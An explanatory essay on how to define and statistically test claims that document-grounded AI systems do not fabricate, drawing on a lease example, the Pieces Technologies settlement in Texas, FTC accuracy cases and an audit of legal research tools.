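# Measuring the Absence of Fabrication in Document-Grounded AI Systems

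## What it means to say that a system does not fabricate

A grounded system is an AI system meant to answer from documents that a user supplies or that it retrieves, not from what its language model learned in training. Lawyers use grounded systems to research case law, hospitals use them to summarise records, and some search engines now reply in prose with links to web pages. Vendors often say that these products do not make things up. This claim can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

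A system fabricates if it presents a statement, quotation or source as coming from the documents when they do not contain or support it. The more common word, hallucination, has no settled definition. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes factuality hallucination, which conflicts with knowledge of the world, from faithfulness hallucination, which conflicts with the model's input. Two people who agree about every answer a product gave can therefore still disagree about whether it hallucinates, because they define the word differently.

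### How a grounded system works

The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of legal research tools, describes two main steps, retrieval and generation. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the collection into short passages, called chunks, and indexes them, usually by turning each into a list of numbers so that passages of similar meaning sit close together. When a question arrives, the system finds the passages closest to it. Many systems then use a second model, called a reranker, to reorder these passages by relevance. The best passages and the question go into the prompt, the text that the language model receives, and the model writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time.

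Magesh and colleagues liken this to answering with the book open. The comparison is fair, but a student with an open book can still write from memory. Similarly, the passages make some wordings more probable, but ordinary generation does not restrict the model to their content.

*SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) surveys newer, agentic systems in which the model itself issues queries, processes the results and then either searches again or stops. The model stores its intermediate conclusions in a working memory that later steps build on, so an early fabrication can carry through to the final answer.

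Every step can go wrong, and the early ones often do their damage by leaving a gap that the model then fills. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a system of this design and sorted its mistakes by the step that caused them:

- Splitting: oversized chunks mixed a cleaning company's risk management with other topics, and the model offered that material as the company's system for safeguarding assets, a question the documents could not answer.
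- Search: a question about two companies' financing brought back passages on only one of them, and the answer passed off an acquisition as a financing.
- Reranking: irrelevant passages that mentioned New York rose to the top, and the model placed a company on the New York Stock Exchange without any support.
- Generation: in reply to a request for a patient's medical history, the model supplied Parkinson's disease, which appeared nowhere in its passages.

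Leung and colleagues concluded that fabrication is relatively rare compared with other failures. Their automatic classifier put only 34 of the 832 wrong answers to 3,108 English questions under "fabricated content". That count is somewhat doubtful because the category leaves out questions that the documents cannot answer. The classifier also assigns an error to the generation step only when the model had enough material, so an answer invented after a failed search counts as a search error. Another 178 answers went under "misinterpretation", where the model misreports its passages, and a reader who relied on those answers might well call them fabrications too. The classifier matched human annotators on the type of error only 40.3% of the time. After the team improved the document splitting and passed more passages to the model, wrong answers fell to 534 while "fabricated content" rose from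 34 to 53. The rise may be noise from a weak classifier, but the drop in total errors does not show that fabrication fell.

When the passages do not contain the answer, the system should abstain, or decline to answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. This definition lets a tester separate failures of search from failures of generation. The leading models of 2024 often gave a wrong answer when they should have abstained.

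The problem persists in newer models. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 300 questions about Minecraft features that entered the game's public wiki only after the cut-off date of the documents supplied. Without documents, the models replied that they lacked the answer 17.1% of the time on average. One search raised that to 56.4%, but allowing up to two more lowered it to 46.4%. In one case, a model correctly abstained on a question about an unfamiliar creature, then searched again and answered from a passage about a different creature. Some failures were unsupported denials, as when a model replied that the game had no copper horse armour, although nothing in its documents established this. On a separate set of questions that the documents could answer, the search step retrieved the needed passage 91.0% of the time, so even a model that relied only on the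 retrieved passages would have lacked the needed one in about one case in eleven.

### Four sentences about a lease

An invented example makes the different failures easier to tell apart. A tenant in England uploads a lease with five clauses:

1. The rent is £900 a month.
2. The tenant pays a deposit of £900. When the tenancy ends, the landlord returns it, less the cost of repairing any damage.
3. The tenant may not keep pets.
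4. The tenant may end the tenancy by giving two months' written notice.
5. The landlord may enter the flat at any time without notice.

The tenant asks how to move out and recover the deposit. The system replies: "You must give two months' written notice (clause 4). The landlord must return your deposit within 14 days (clause 2). You must have the carpets professionally cleaned before you leave (clause 9). The landlord must keep your deposit in a government-approved protection scheme."

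| Statement | Does the lease support it? | Does the cited clause exist? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months' notice | Yes | Yes | Sound |
| Deposit back within 14 days | No | Yes | Misgrounded |
| Professional carpet cleaning | No | No | Invented source |
| Deposit protection scheme | No | No citation | True but unsupported |

The notice sentence has citation correctness: clause 4 supports it. (Whether the system actually used clause 4 to produce the sentence is a separate property, citation faithfulness.)

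The 14-day deadline is misgrounded, meaning that the source cited for it is real but does not support it. Clause 2 concerns the deposit but sets no deadline. A tenant who checks the citation will find a clause on the right subject and may stop reading there. The carpet sentence cites a clause that does not exist. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, regard references to non-existent documents as relatively easy to spot, and here a tenant need only count the clauses. Magesh and colleagues consider misgrounded answers potentially more dangerous than outright invention, because a reader must open the source and understand it to notice the error.

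The sentence about the protection scheme is harder to classify, because English law does impose that duty on most private landlords but the lease does not mention it. Magesh and colleagues would class a correct statement without a citation as "ungrounded", which they count as an incomplete answer, not a hallucination. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, a collection of hard cases in summarisation, would call it a "benign" hallucination, meaning that it is absent from the source but supported by world knowledge. Whether it is a fabrication depends on how the product presents its answers. If the tenant is told on screen that everything comes from the lease, the sentence is a fabrication, even if the tenant finds it useful.

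An answer can also be faithful to its document without being correct. Suppose the tenant asks whether the landlord may walk in unannounced. "Yes (clause 5)" is faithful to the lease but poor legal advice, since English law generally entitles a tenant to notice. In a starker example from Bao and colleagues, a passage states that water has a smell, so the true statement "water is odorless" is a hallucination by their definition.

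A test that scores answers only for truth will miss some failures of grounding. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly in 35–62% of cases where the context was insufficient. Some of those answers may have drawn on partial clues in the passages, but a truth test would pass all of them regardless of where they came from.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that anyone alleging hallucination should first specify the reference world that settles what is true, the part of it that the model can see, and the rule for resolving conflicts between sources. For the tenant, the reference world might be the lease or English law, and clause 5 shows why the conflict rule matters. What the model can see matters if, for example, the search step returns only clauses 1 to 3 and the system reports that the lease sets no notice period. That statement contradicts the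 lease but not the passages in the prompt.

### Never, rarely, or impossible by design

"Does not fabricate" has at least three readings. The literal one is that the system never fabricates, on any question or document. One confirmed fabrication refutes this claim, so deliberately difficult questions are a good way to test it. No number of fabrication-free answers can prove it, because the next answer may contain a fabrication. Proving it would require showing that the system's mechanism cannot produce an unsupported output from any input, and there is no such argument for a language model that composes freely from its passages.

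A vendor may instead mean that its system fabricates less often than some stated rate. Tests can support this statistical claim, but not if they use difficult questions chosen to provoke failure. The tester needs cases that represent ordinary use, enough of them to rule out a higher rate, and a reliable way to recognise a fabrication.

Or the vendor may mean that the product's design prevents one narrow kind of fabrication. Software could look up every cited clause number in the lease before the tenant sees the answer, and delete any citation without a match, such as the one to Clause 9. The evidence for this claim is a description of the check, an argument that every answer passes through it, and tests for bugs in the code. Counting failures in a sample of answers adds little except to help catch such bugs.

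Guarantees of this kind are the strongest available, but also the easiest to read too much into. The lookup does not catch the 14-day deadline, because its citation is real. It also removes the reference to clause 9 but leaves the carpet sentence in place, so readers lose the one sign that the sentence is false. A buyer therefore needs to know how much of the risk comes from the narrow kind of fabrication. Magesh and colleagues, for example, judged that one legal research tool's citations were "hallucination-free" only in the sense that they linked to real documents.

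### What a testable claim must fix

Here is a version of the vendor's claim that someone could check: "With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 200 of the statements that the assistant makes to tenants about their own leases lack support in the lease." It fixes five things:

- the event counted (a statement without support in the lease)
- the counting unit (statements)
- the target traffic (tenants' real questions about their own leases)
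- the rate (1 in 200)
- the confidence (95%)

If any of them is left open, the figure can change a lot without any change in the product. Changing which events count is enough. When Bao and colleagues had people mark summaries by ten models, 49% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained a clear and unwanted hallucination. Counting questionable and benign cases as well raised the figure to 84% and moved the model from fourth place to joint seventh. The difference comes entirely from the definition. Neither figure describes everyday use, because the benchmark includes only hard cases.

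A fabrication rate depends on its counting unit, which may be the answer, the citation or the statement. The lease assistant failed in its only answer, in two of its three citations, and in two or three of its four statements, depending on how one judges the statement about the protection scheme. The gap between the per-answer and per-statement rates grows with the length of the answers. If 1 statement in 200 is a fabrication and failures are independent, about one in ten answers of 20 statements contains at least one fabrication.

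Target traffic means the real queries and documents the claim is supposed to cover. Outsiders seldom know what it looks like. Magesh and colleagues observe that only the providers of legal tools know the natural mix of queries. The researchers' own questions are deliberately challenging, and they do not present the failure rate on those questions as an estimate for that mix.

The failure rate is the share of counting units in the target traffic that contain a fabrication. A system that refuses every question has a failure rate of zero, so a low rate means little without knowing how often the system answers. Thakur and colleagues tested a small model specially trained to abstain. It correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

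Nobody can inspect all the traffic, so a tester examines a sample, which should be drawn at random. Suppose a random sample of 1,000 statements contains 3 fabrications. That rate of 0.3% is within the promised 0.5%, but a system with a true rate of 0.7% would produce 3 or fewer fabrications about one time in twelve. The tester should therefore report the upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at the stated confidence. Here the bound at 95% confidence is just under 0.8%, so the vendor has not shown that its system meets the promised rate. "95% confidence" means that over many repeated samples, the method would set the bound too low at most 5% of the time. Even a sample with no failures leaves an upper bound above zero. One bad search can also spoil several statements in the same answer, so 1,000 statements drawn from 50 answers are weaker evidence than 1,000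 drawn from separate answers.

Measuring fabrication requires a judge, the person or model that decides whether the documents support an output. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real fabrications that it flags, and low sensitivity makes a system look safer than it is. Its specificity is the share of supported outputs that it leaves unflagged. When fabrications are rare, even a judge with high specificity can flag more supported outputs than real fabrications. If 10 outputs in 1,000 are fabrications, a judge with 95% specificity will wrongly flag about 50 of the other 990.

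Human judges have this difficulty too. Most of the annotators that Bao and colleagues recruited were specialists in detecting hallucinations, yet their agreement before discussion was sometimes no better than chance. Agreement is higher on simpler judgements. Thakur and colleagues used a model to sort responses into abstentions, denials and attempted answers, and in a check of 70 responses it matched the majority of three human annotators 96% of the time.

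## A clinical summary tool said to err less than once in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells hospitals a grounded system that reads a patient's electronic record and drafts a "working summary" of their condition and treatment. Doctors, nurses and case managers use these summaries to hand patients over between shifts and to plan discharges. By 2024 the company was advertising a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In doing so, it conceded that the system sometimes fabricates but promised that it very rarely does so in a way that matters.

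The company had started with a weaker claim. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than 1 million summaries for over 72,000 patients, with a severe hallucination rate below 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. It partly credited "human-in-the-loop supervision" for the rate, which it guaranteed by contract. Its chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, added that the company was on track for less than 1 error in 1 million summaries.

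A contractual guarantee determines who pays for a breach, but a hospital can invoke it only after finding the errors. The company also contrasted its rate with studies in which as many as 10% of patient records contained serious factual errors. That comparison is weak because one rate counts summaries and the other counts records, and because a system can copy a mistake from a record without fabricating anything.

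### The settlement and the dispute over it

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company. His office said in a press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024), that the advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending patient data to the company in real time. The office gave no error rate of its own and described no test of the product.

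According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the state objected in particular to two figures, a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" rate below 1 per 100,000. The two limits are equal, so a buyer could not tell from them whether critical errors were rarer than severe ones.

The settlement was an "assurance of voluntary compliance", in which the company denied wrongdoing. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) explains that the company paid no penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation. The article also says that for five years, any accuracy figures in the company's marketing must be consistent with an independent auditor's findings. The company must also tell customers and users more explicitly how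 to use the product and how it could cause harm. Under the state statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58*, failure to comply with an assurance is prima facie evidence of a violation, meaning that it establishes one unless the company can rebut it.

The company disputed the official account the day it became news. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reports the company's claim that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The company objected that the assurance does not mention safety and concerns only how it reported its rates within a classification of errors by severity. It added that no industry-wide classification existed for such summaries and that it had spent several years building its own.

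Neither the 2023 announcement nor the 2024 reply explains how the company calculated the rate, nor does Fierce Healthcare's account of the settlement. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many summaries were reviewed, by whom, or whether the figure includes errors that a human supervisor corrected before a clinician saw them. The unit is also uncertain. Amarasingham's forecast counted summaries, and the later figure is most naturally read that way too, but "1 per 100,000" could also refer to statements. If each summary contained 20 statements, that rate would allow a severe error in about 1 summary in 5,000.

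The definition of "severe" matters as much as the number. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five language models' answers to orthodontics questions, reports two rates for each model, one for all hallucinations and one for those in a "clinically consequential" tier. The researchers defined that tier themselves and caution that it does not record actual harm to patients. Counting only serious errors is reasonable, and a hospital may well care about those most, but a vendor that decides which errors are serious can lower its rate by narrowing the definition.

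### How many summaries it would take

Suppose that the company wants to prove its claim from scratch. It draws n summaries at random from ordinary use, and reviewers who never miss a severe error find none. If the true failure rate is p and each summary fails independently of the others, a single summary is free of severe errors with probability 1 − p, and the whole sample is with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

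(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is roughly p = 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean sample of 300 summaries gives an upper bound of about 1%, and one of 3,000 gives about 0.1%.

For a bound of 1 in 100,000, the exact formula requires 299,572 summaries without a single severe error. If reviewers do find errors, the sample has to be larger:

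| Severe errors found | Summaries needed | Review time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299,572 | about 25,000 hours |
| 1 | about 474,000 | about 39,500 hours |
| 2 | about 630,000 | about 52,500 hours |

The company must choose its row before it starts. If it plans for 299,572 summaries, finds one error and then extends the review to 474,000, it gives itself a second chance to pass. A system with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

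At 1,800 working hours a year, 25,000 hours would occupy about 14 full-time reviewers for a year. Five minutes per summary may be too little, since the reviewer has to compare the summary with the patient's record. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* describes a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel in which a well-trained clinician needed an average of 92 minutes to label one AI-generated summary. At that pace, the smallest sample in the table would take about 459,000 hours. A reviewer who looks only for severe errors should work faster than one who labels everything, so the actual time is probably between 25,000 and 459,000 hours.

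The company's 2023 claim of a rate below 1 in 1,000 was far easier to support. It required 2,995 clean summaries, or about 250 hours of review at five minutes each. Supporting Amarasingham's forecast of less than 1 in 1 million would require about 3 million clean summaries, three times as many as the software had written when he made the forecast.

A vendor whose claim is true can also easily fail the zero-failure test. Suppose the system's true error rate is 1 in 200,000, half the advertised limit. The sample of 299,572 summaries would then contain about 1.5 severe errors on average. The chance that it contains none is only about 22%, so the vendor would fail about 78% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, the vendor would need a system with an error rate about 58 times lower than advertised.

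A larger sample that allows some errors is fairer. If the test used about 1.94 million summaries and allowed up to 12 severe errors, a vendor with half the advertised error rate would pass about 80% of the time, while a vendor with exactly the advertised rate would still pass only 5% of the time. But the review would take about 162,000 hours. Few companies would pay for that, which is one reason to look for methods that need fewer reviews.

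Disproving the claim can take much less work. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 2,995 summaries would have a 95% chance of containing at least one severe error. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, that chance would be only about 3%. So 250 hours of review would probably expose a claim that was wrong by a factor of 100, but probably not one that was wrong by a factor of two.

### Several summaries of the same patient

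All of these figures are based on the assumption that summaries fail independently, but hospital summaries do not. The 2023 figures work out at about 14 summaries per patient. If a doctor's note mentions that a patient's mother had breast cancer and the model attributes the cancer to the patient, it may well repeat the mistake in the next day's summary, which draws on much the same record. Equally, if a patient's record is short and clear, 14 error-free summaries are little more evidence of reliability than one.

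Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which a sample must grow to make up for its clustering:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of summaries per patient, and ρ (rho) measures how strongly the outcomes for one patient are correlated. If ρ is 0, the summaries are independent and the design effect is 1. If ρ is 1, all of a patient's summaries have the same outcome and the design effect is m, so 14 summaries give only as much information as one. For rare errors, ρ is roughly the chance that a second summary of a patient contains a severe error, given that the first one does.

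Suppose m = 14 and ρ = 0.1. The design effect is then 1 + 13 × 0.1 = 2.3, so the company needs about 689,000 clean summaries instead of 299,572. A sample of 299,572 clean summaries is equivalent to only about 130,000 independent ones, which raises the upper bound from 1 to about 2.3 per 100,000. The formula is only approximate for a sample with no failures, because it comes from the variance of an estimated rate. The value of 0.1 for ρ is also a guess. The company would have to estimate ρ from its own errors, and if they are as rare as it claims, it will have few errors to use.

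It could avoid the problem by reviewing only one summary per patient. That would require 299,572 patients, more than four times as many as the software had served by August 2023.

Summaries also cluster by template, because the company customises its output for each hospital. Thousands of summaries may share a template, and a fault in how it handles, say, discontinued drugs could affect many of them at once. With 10,000 summaries per template, even a ρ of 0.001 gives a design effect of about 11, which raises the required sample to about 3.3 million. Even a large review of one hospital's template also provides little evidence about another's.

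Software updates also make the error rate hard to measure. Amarasingham described the rate in 2023 as "improving rapidly". If so, a sample collected over several months gives an average across versions, and the current version may be better or worse than that average. A vendor that revises its product every few weeks may never collect 299,572 summaries from the version it is selling.

### What complaints can and cannot show

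A company with millions of summaries in use might instead cite how few complaints its users have made. Pieces had reported more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024. At the claimed rate, about 54 of them would contain a severe error. If clinicians had complained about only three, would that support the claim?

It would not, because a complaint requires a clinician to notice the error, attribute it to the software and report it. Suppose clinicians report 1 severe error in 20. A system that errs at the claimed rate would then generate about three complaints. But if they report only 1 in 200, a system ten times worse, with 540 severe errors, would also generate about three. Nobody can tell these two systems apart without knowing what share of errors clinicians report.

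That share may be low for this kind of product. To spot a fabricated diagnosis, a clinician has to check the record, which the summary is supposed to make unnecessary. The company said its software saved each user between 30 minutes and 2 hours per shift. Some of that saving presumably comes from reading less of the record, which leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake. An error may also surface only after the patient has gone home, when nobody connects it to a summary written days earlier.

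Counting corrections has the same weakness. In the 2023 announcement, Nicholas Desai, chief medical officer of Houston Methodist Sugar Land hospital, pointed to the low percentage of edits that clinicians made to the summaries. This is some evidence that clinicians found the summaries useful, but a clinician who does not notice a fabrication will not edit it out.

Complaints set a lower limit on the number of severe errors. Enough of them could refute the claim, but no number of complaints, including zero, can show that the rate is low. Ten confirmed severe errors among 5.4 million summaries mean that the software made at least ten, or about 1.9 per million. A system with a severe error rate of 1 in 100,000 would make 70 or more such errors in 5.4 million summaries only about one time in fifty, so 70 confirmed complaints would be strong evidence against the claim.

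To estimate the error rate from complaints, the company would need to know how many errors go unreported. Reviewers could check a random sample of summaries and count how many of the severe errors they found had already drawn a complaint. But at the claimed rate, they would have to read about 100,000 summaries to find a single error, so the company would still need the large review that the complaints were meant to replace.

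### What the law asks of an accuracy claim

Under consumer-protection law, a regulator can object that a company lacked adequate evidence for an advertised error rate when it made the claim. The regulator therefore does not always have to establish the true rate.

The clearest recent example is Workado, which sold a tool for telling AI-generated text from human writing. The tool is not a grounded system, but Workado made a similarly precise claim, advertising it as "98 percent" accurate. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had put its accuracy on general-purpose content at 53%. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the FTC also alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, whereas Workado's users submitted marketing copy. Even a sound test on academic writing would therefore not have supported the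 claim, because it would have left out the kind of text users submitted.

The FTC approved its final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may not make claims about the tool's effectiveness without "competent and reliable evidence", and it must keep that evidence and file annual compliance reports for four years. The passage quoted by CyberScoop requires Workado to have the evidence when it first makes a claim and each time it repeats it. This is demanding for a product that changes often, since a test of last year's model may not support claims about the current one.

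It is unsettled whether a vendor that advertises an error rate of 1 in 100,000 must have a sample large enough to support that figure at 95% confidence. The law firm Crowell & Moring advised clients in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for AI performance claims were still developing and would probably require information about a model's testing and training. Still, it would be odd to accept a few thousand clean summaries as reliable evidence for the figure, because a system with 100 times that error rate could produce the same result.

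The FTC treats claims that something is absent like any other claims. In another case, it finalised an order against IntelliVision Technologies, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender or racial bias. The agency again alleged that the claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated.

If Privacy World's description is right, the Texas terms go further than the Workado order in one respect, by bringing in an outside auditor. But an independent auditor would need just as large a sample. A company in this position could comply more easily by advertising only what its evidence supports. After 3,000 independent summaries with no severe errors, it could honestly claim a severe error rate below 1 in 1,000, if it also disclosed what it counts as severe.

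In 2026 the FTC continued to pursue companies over what they say about AI. DLA Piper (2026) describes a case against CMG, which sells advertising services, as a sign that the agency will act when the misled customers are businesses, such as hospitals. The proposed orders concern the features of CMG's services and its use of voice data, not an error rate. CFO Dive reported a settlement with the startup Air AI over promises about earnings, business growth and refunds. The agency largely suspended the settlement's $18 million judgment because the company and its operators could not pay.

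Holland & Knight (2026) describe the agency's current policy as a "dual approach" in which it has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that allegedly deceive customers about those capabilities. The policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026 has little bearing on advertised error rates, although its title includes the word "accuracy". Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the statement addresses developers who alter their models' outputs to satisfy state laws.

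## Legal research tools sold as "hallucination-free"

Pieces Technologies advertised a very low rate of fabrication. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal research, went further and suggested that their AI tools avoided fabrication. In late 2023 both launched grounded systems that answer lawyers' questions from the companies' own collections of cases, statutes and commentary. Thomson Reuters, which owns the research service Westlaw, also bought the startup Casetext for $650 million.

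Magesh and colleagues collected the companies' claims about hallucination. LexisNexis wrote that its tool, Lexis+ AI, "delivers 100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext wrote that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters official wrote that the company avoids hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". None of the companies published evidence for these claims.

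They also used the word "hallucination" differently. LexisNexis's promise covers only "linked" citations, and its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, told Legal Dive that a citation without a link is one the company could not validate against its data. The promise therefore means that a cited source exists, but the answer could still describe it incorrectly. Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, said in a podcast that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". He was evidently thinking of made-up cases and statutes, judging by the context later published by LawNext, the legal technology site that recorded the interview. But another Thomson Reuters executive had defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false", which would include a false account of a real case.

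Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge decided. The citation meets LexisNexis's standard, but the answer, though plausible, is false.

### How the audit worked

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three products: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that draws only on practice articles by the company's lawyers. For comparison, they also asked GPT-4, which had no documents to consult. The results are for the 2024 versions, which the vendors have since updated or replaced.

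The questions came in four groups:

- 80 general research questions, about legal doctrines, court decisions and bar exam problems
- 70 questions whose answers depend on place or date, such as points on which federal appeals courts disagree
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case that makes it theft to absorb sunlight bound for someone's solar panels
- 30 questions of factual recall, such as who wrote an opinion

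The researchers preregistered the questions, filing them with an outside registry before running them (except one they had already tried), so they could not quietly drop questions that the tools answered well. Preregistration did not make the questions typical of what lawyers ask. The researchers later reworded a few questions, but excluding those lowers the legal tools' hallucination rates by only one or two percentage points.

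Three coders divided up the answers and graded them by hand. They first decided whether an answer was correct, and a single false statement, however minor, made it incorrect. If it was correct, they checked its groundedness, meaning whether its key legal points cited sources that supported them. Each answer then received one of three labels:

- **Accurate:** correct and grounded.
- **Hallucinated:** incorrect, or correct but misgrounded.
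- **Incomplete:** a refusal, an irrelevant reply, or a correct answer that cited nothing for a key point.

"Hallucinated" here is broader than fabrication, because the coders compared answers with the law in force, not with the passages the tool had retrieved. In a trial before the audit, Lexis+ AI took a standard for abortion cases from a real decision that described it. The Supreme Court had since overruled that standard, so the researchers class the answer as a hallucination, even though the tool may have reported the decision faithfully. This rule is sensible for testing whether lawyers can rely on a tool, but it means the audit's headline rates do not show how often the tools departed from their documents.

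To test the grading, a fourth coder, who had only the written instructions, graded 48 of the answers again. The two gradings agreed 85.4% of the time, or on 41 of the 48. Some agreement would happen by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The researchers report a kappa of 0.77, which implies that coders would have agreed by chance about 37% of the time. A kappa of 0.77 is good for legal judgements and adequate for measuring hallucination rates of 17% or 33%. It would not be adequate for a tool that hallucinated in 1% of its answers, because disagreements between coders would far outnumber the hallucinations.

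### Results with and without abstentions

The paper's appendix gives the number of hallucinated and incomplete answers, from which the other columns follow:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, share of all 202 | Hallucinated, share excluding incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 | 37 | 34 | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 | 51 | 66 | 33% | 44% |
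| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 | 128 | 34 | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 98 | 17 | 87 | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate, with 34 hallucinated answers each across 202 questions. But Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer to only 74 questions and hallucinated in nearly half of those, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's complete answers.

These figures fit the paper's own chart of hallucinations among direct answers. According to Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI did significantly better on this measure than the two Thomson Reuters tools, whose answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Much of the Thomson Reuters tools' apparent advantage over GPT-4 therefore comes from answering less often.

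The last column only approximates a rate per answer, because "incomplete" includes both refusals and correct answers without citations, and the appendix does not separate them. If those uncited answers count as answers, the rate for Ask Practical Law AI is between 17% and 46%. It is probably closer to 46%, since Thomson Reuters designed the tool to decline questions outside its collection.

A firm that wants to know how often a question will lead to a false answer needs the column that gives false answers as a share of all questions. For a lawyer who already has an answer, the relevant column is the share of answers that are false, which is also closer to what "hallucination-free" implies.

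Excluding incomplete answers makes the tools harder to compare, because they abstained on different questions. Westlaw's answers were incomplete for 23 of the 30 factual recall questions, compared with 14 for Lexis+ AI. But this difference does not explain the gap between their rates, which are 22% for Lexis+ AI and 42% for Westlaw without the factual recall questions.

Length explains more of the difference between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and longer answers have more room for errors. If errors occur independently at a constant rate per word, about 31% of Lexis+ AI's answers would have contained a hallucination at 350 words, instead of 21%. On this rough estimate, length accounts for a little under half of the difference. It cannot explain the result for Ask Practical Law AI, which wrote the shortest answers of the three, at 175 words.

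The same effect makes a hallucination rate per answer look much worse than a rate per statement. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight research systems, none of them a vendor's product, on European data protection law and a national civil code. On the data protection questions, a system that used GPT-5 made about 18 statements per answer. Only 1.5% of its statements were unsupported or contradicted, but 20% of its answers contained at least one such statement.

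### Why the tools went wrong

The legal tools list the documents they retrieve, though not the exact passages that reach the model. Magesh and colleagues could therefore infer likely causes for each hallucination, and often found more than one:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
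| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI failed most often at the search step. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about the unrelated term "moral turpitude". A source can also be inapplicable because it comes from the wrong jurisdiction, concerns the wrong statute, or is a case that a later court has overruled.

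Westlaw often found relevant material but described it incorrectly. According to one answer, the court in a dispute over property in the online game Second Life had recognised players' rights in the digital content they created, but the cited passage only described an announcement by the defendant. According to another, the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which a state court cannot do.

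Reasoning errors are the closest of these categories to fabrication, since the tool often had the right document and misreported it. They contributed to about 40 of Westlaw's 66 hallucinated answers and about 10 of Lexis+ AI's 34, or roughly 20% and 5% of all questions. However, not every reasoning error is a fabrication, and some fabrications may fall under other causes.

The researchers also noticed that Westlaw stated points of law from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspect the software adds citations after writing the answer and omits any case Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, this safeguard against bad citations removes evidence that the statement is wrong.

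### What 202 questions can show

A single failure refutes a claim of "never" only if the vendor ruled out that kind of failure. The claim that Westlaw avoids hallucinations fails under any of the definitions above, because the tool attributed a statement about deadlines to a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Dahn's "nearly zero" is harder to assess because Magesh and colleagues describe outright inventions as occasional and do not count them separately in their published tables.

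LexisNexis mostly keeps its narrower promise. The researchers accept that Lexis+ AI's links lead to real documents, although they mention a 2024 report that the tool had cited cases dated 2025. They object that the promise means little, since a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also satisfy it. The audit did not test Casetext's CoCounsel, so it provides no evidence about Casetext's promise.

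Even a perfect result would not have shown that a tool was hallucination-free. By the rule of three, 202 answers without a hallucination would have given a 95% upper bound of about 1.5% on the hallucination rate, and only for questions like those in the test. A tool that hallucinates in 1% of its answers would pass such a test about 13% of the time.

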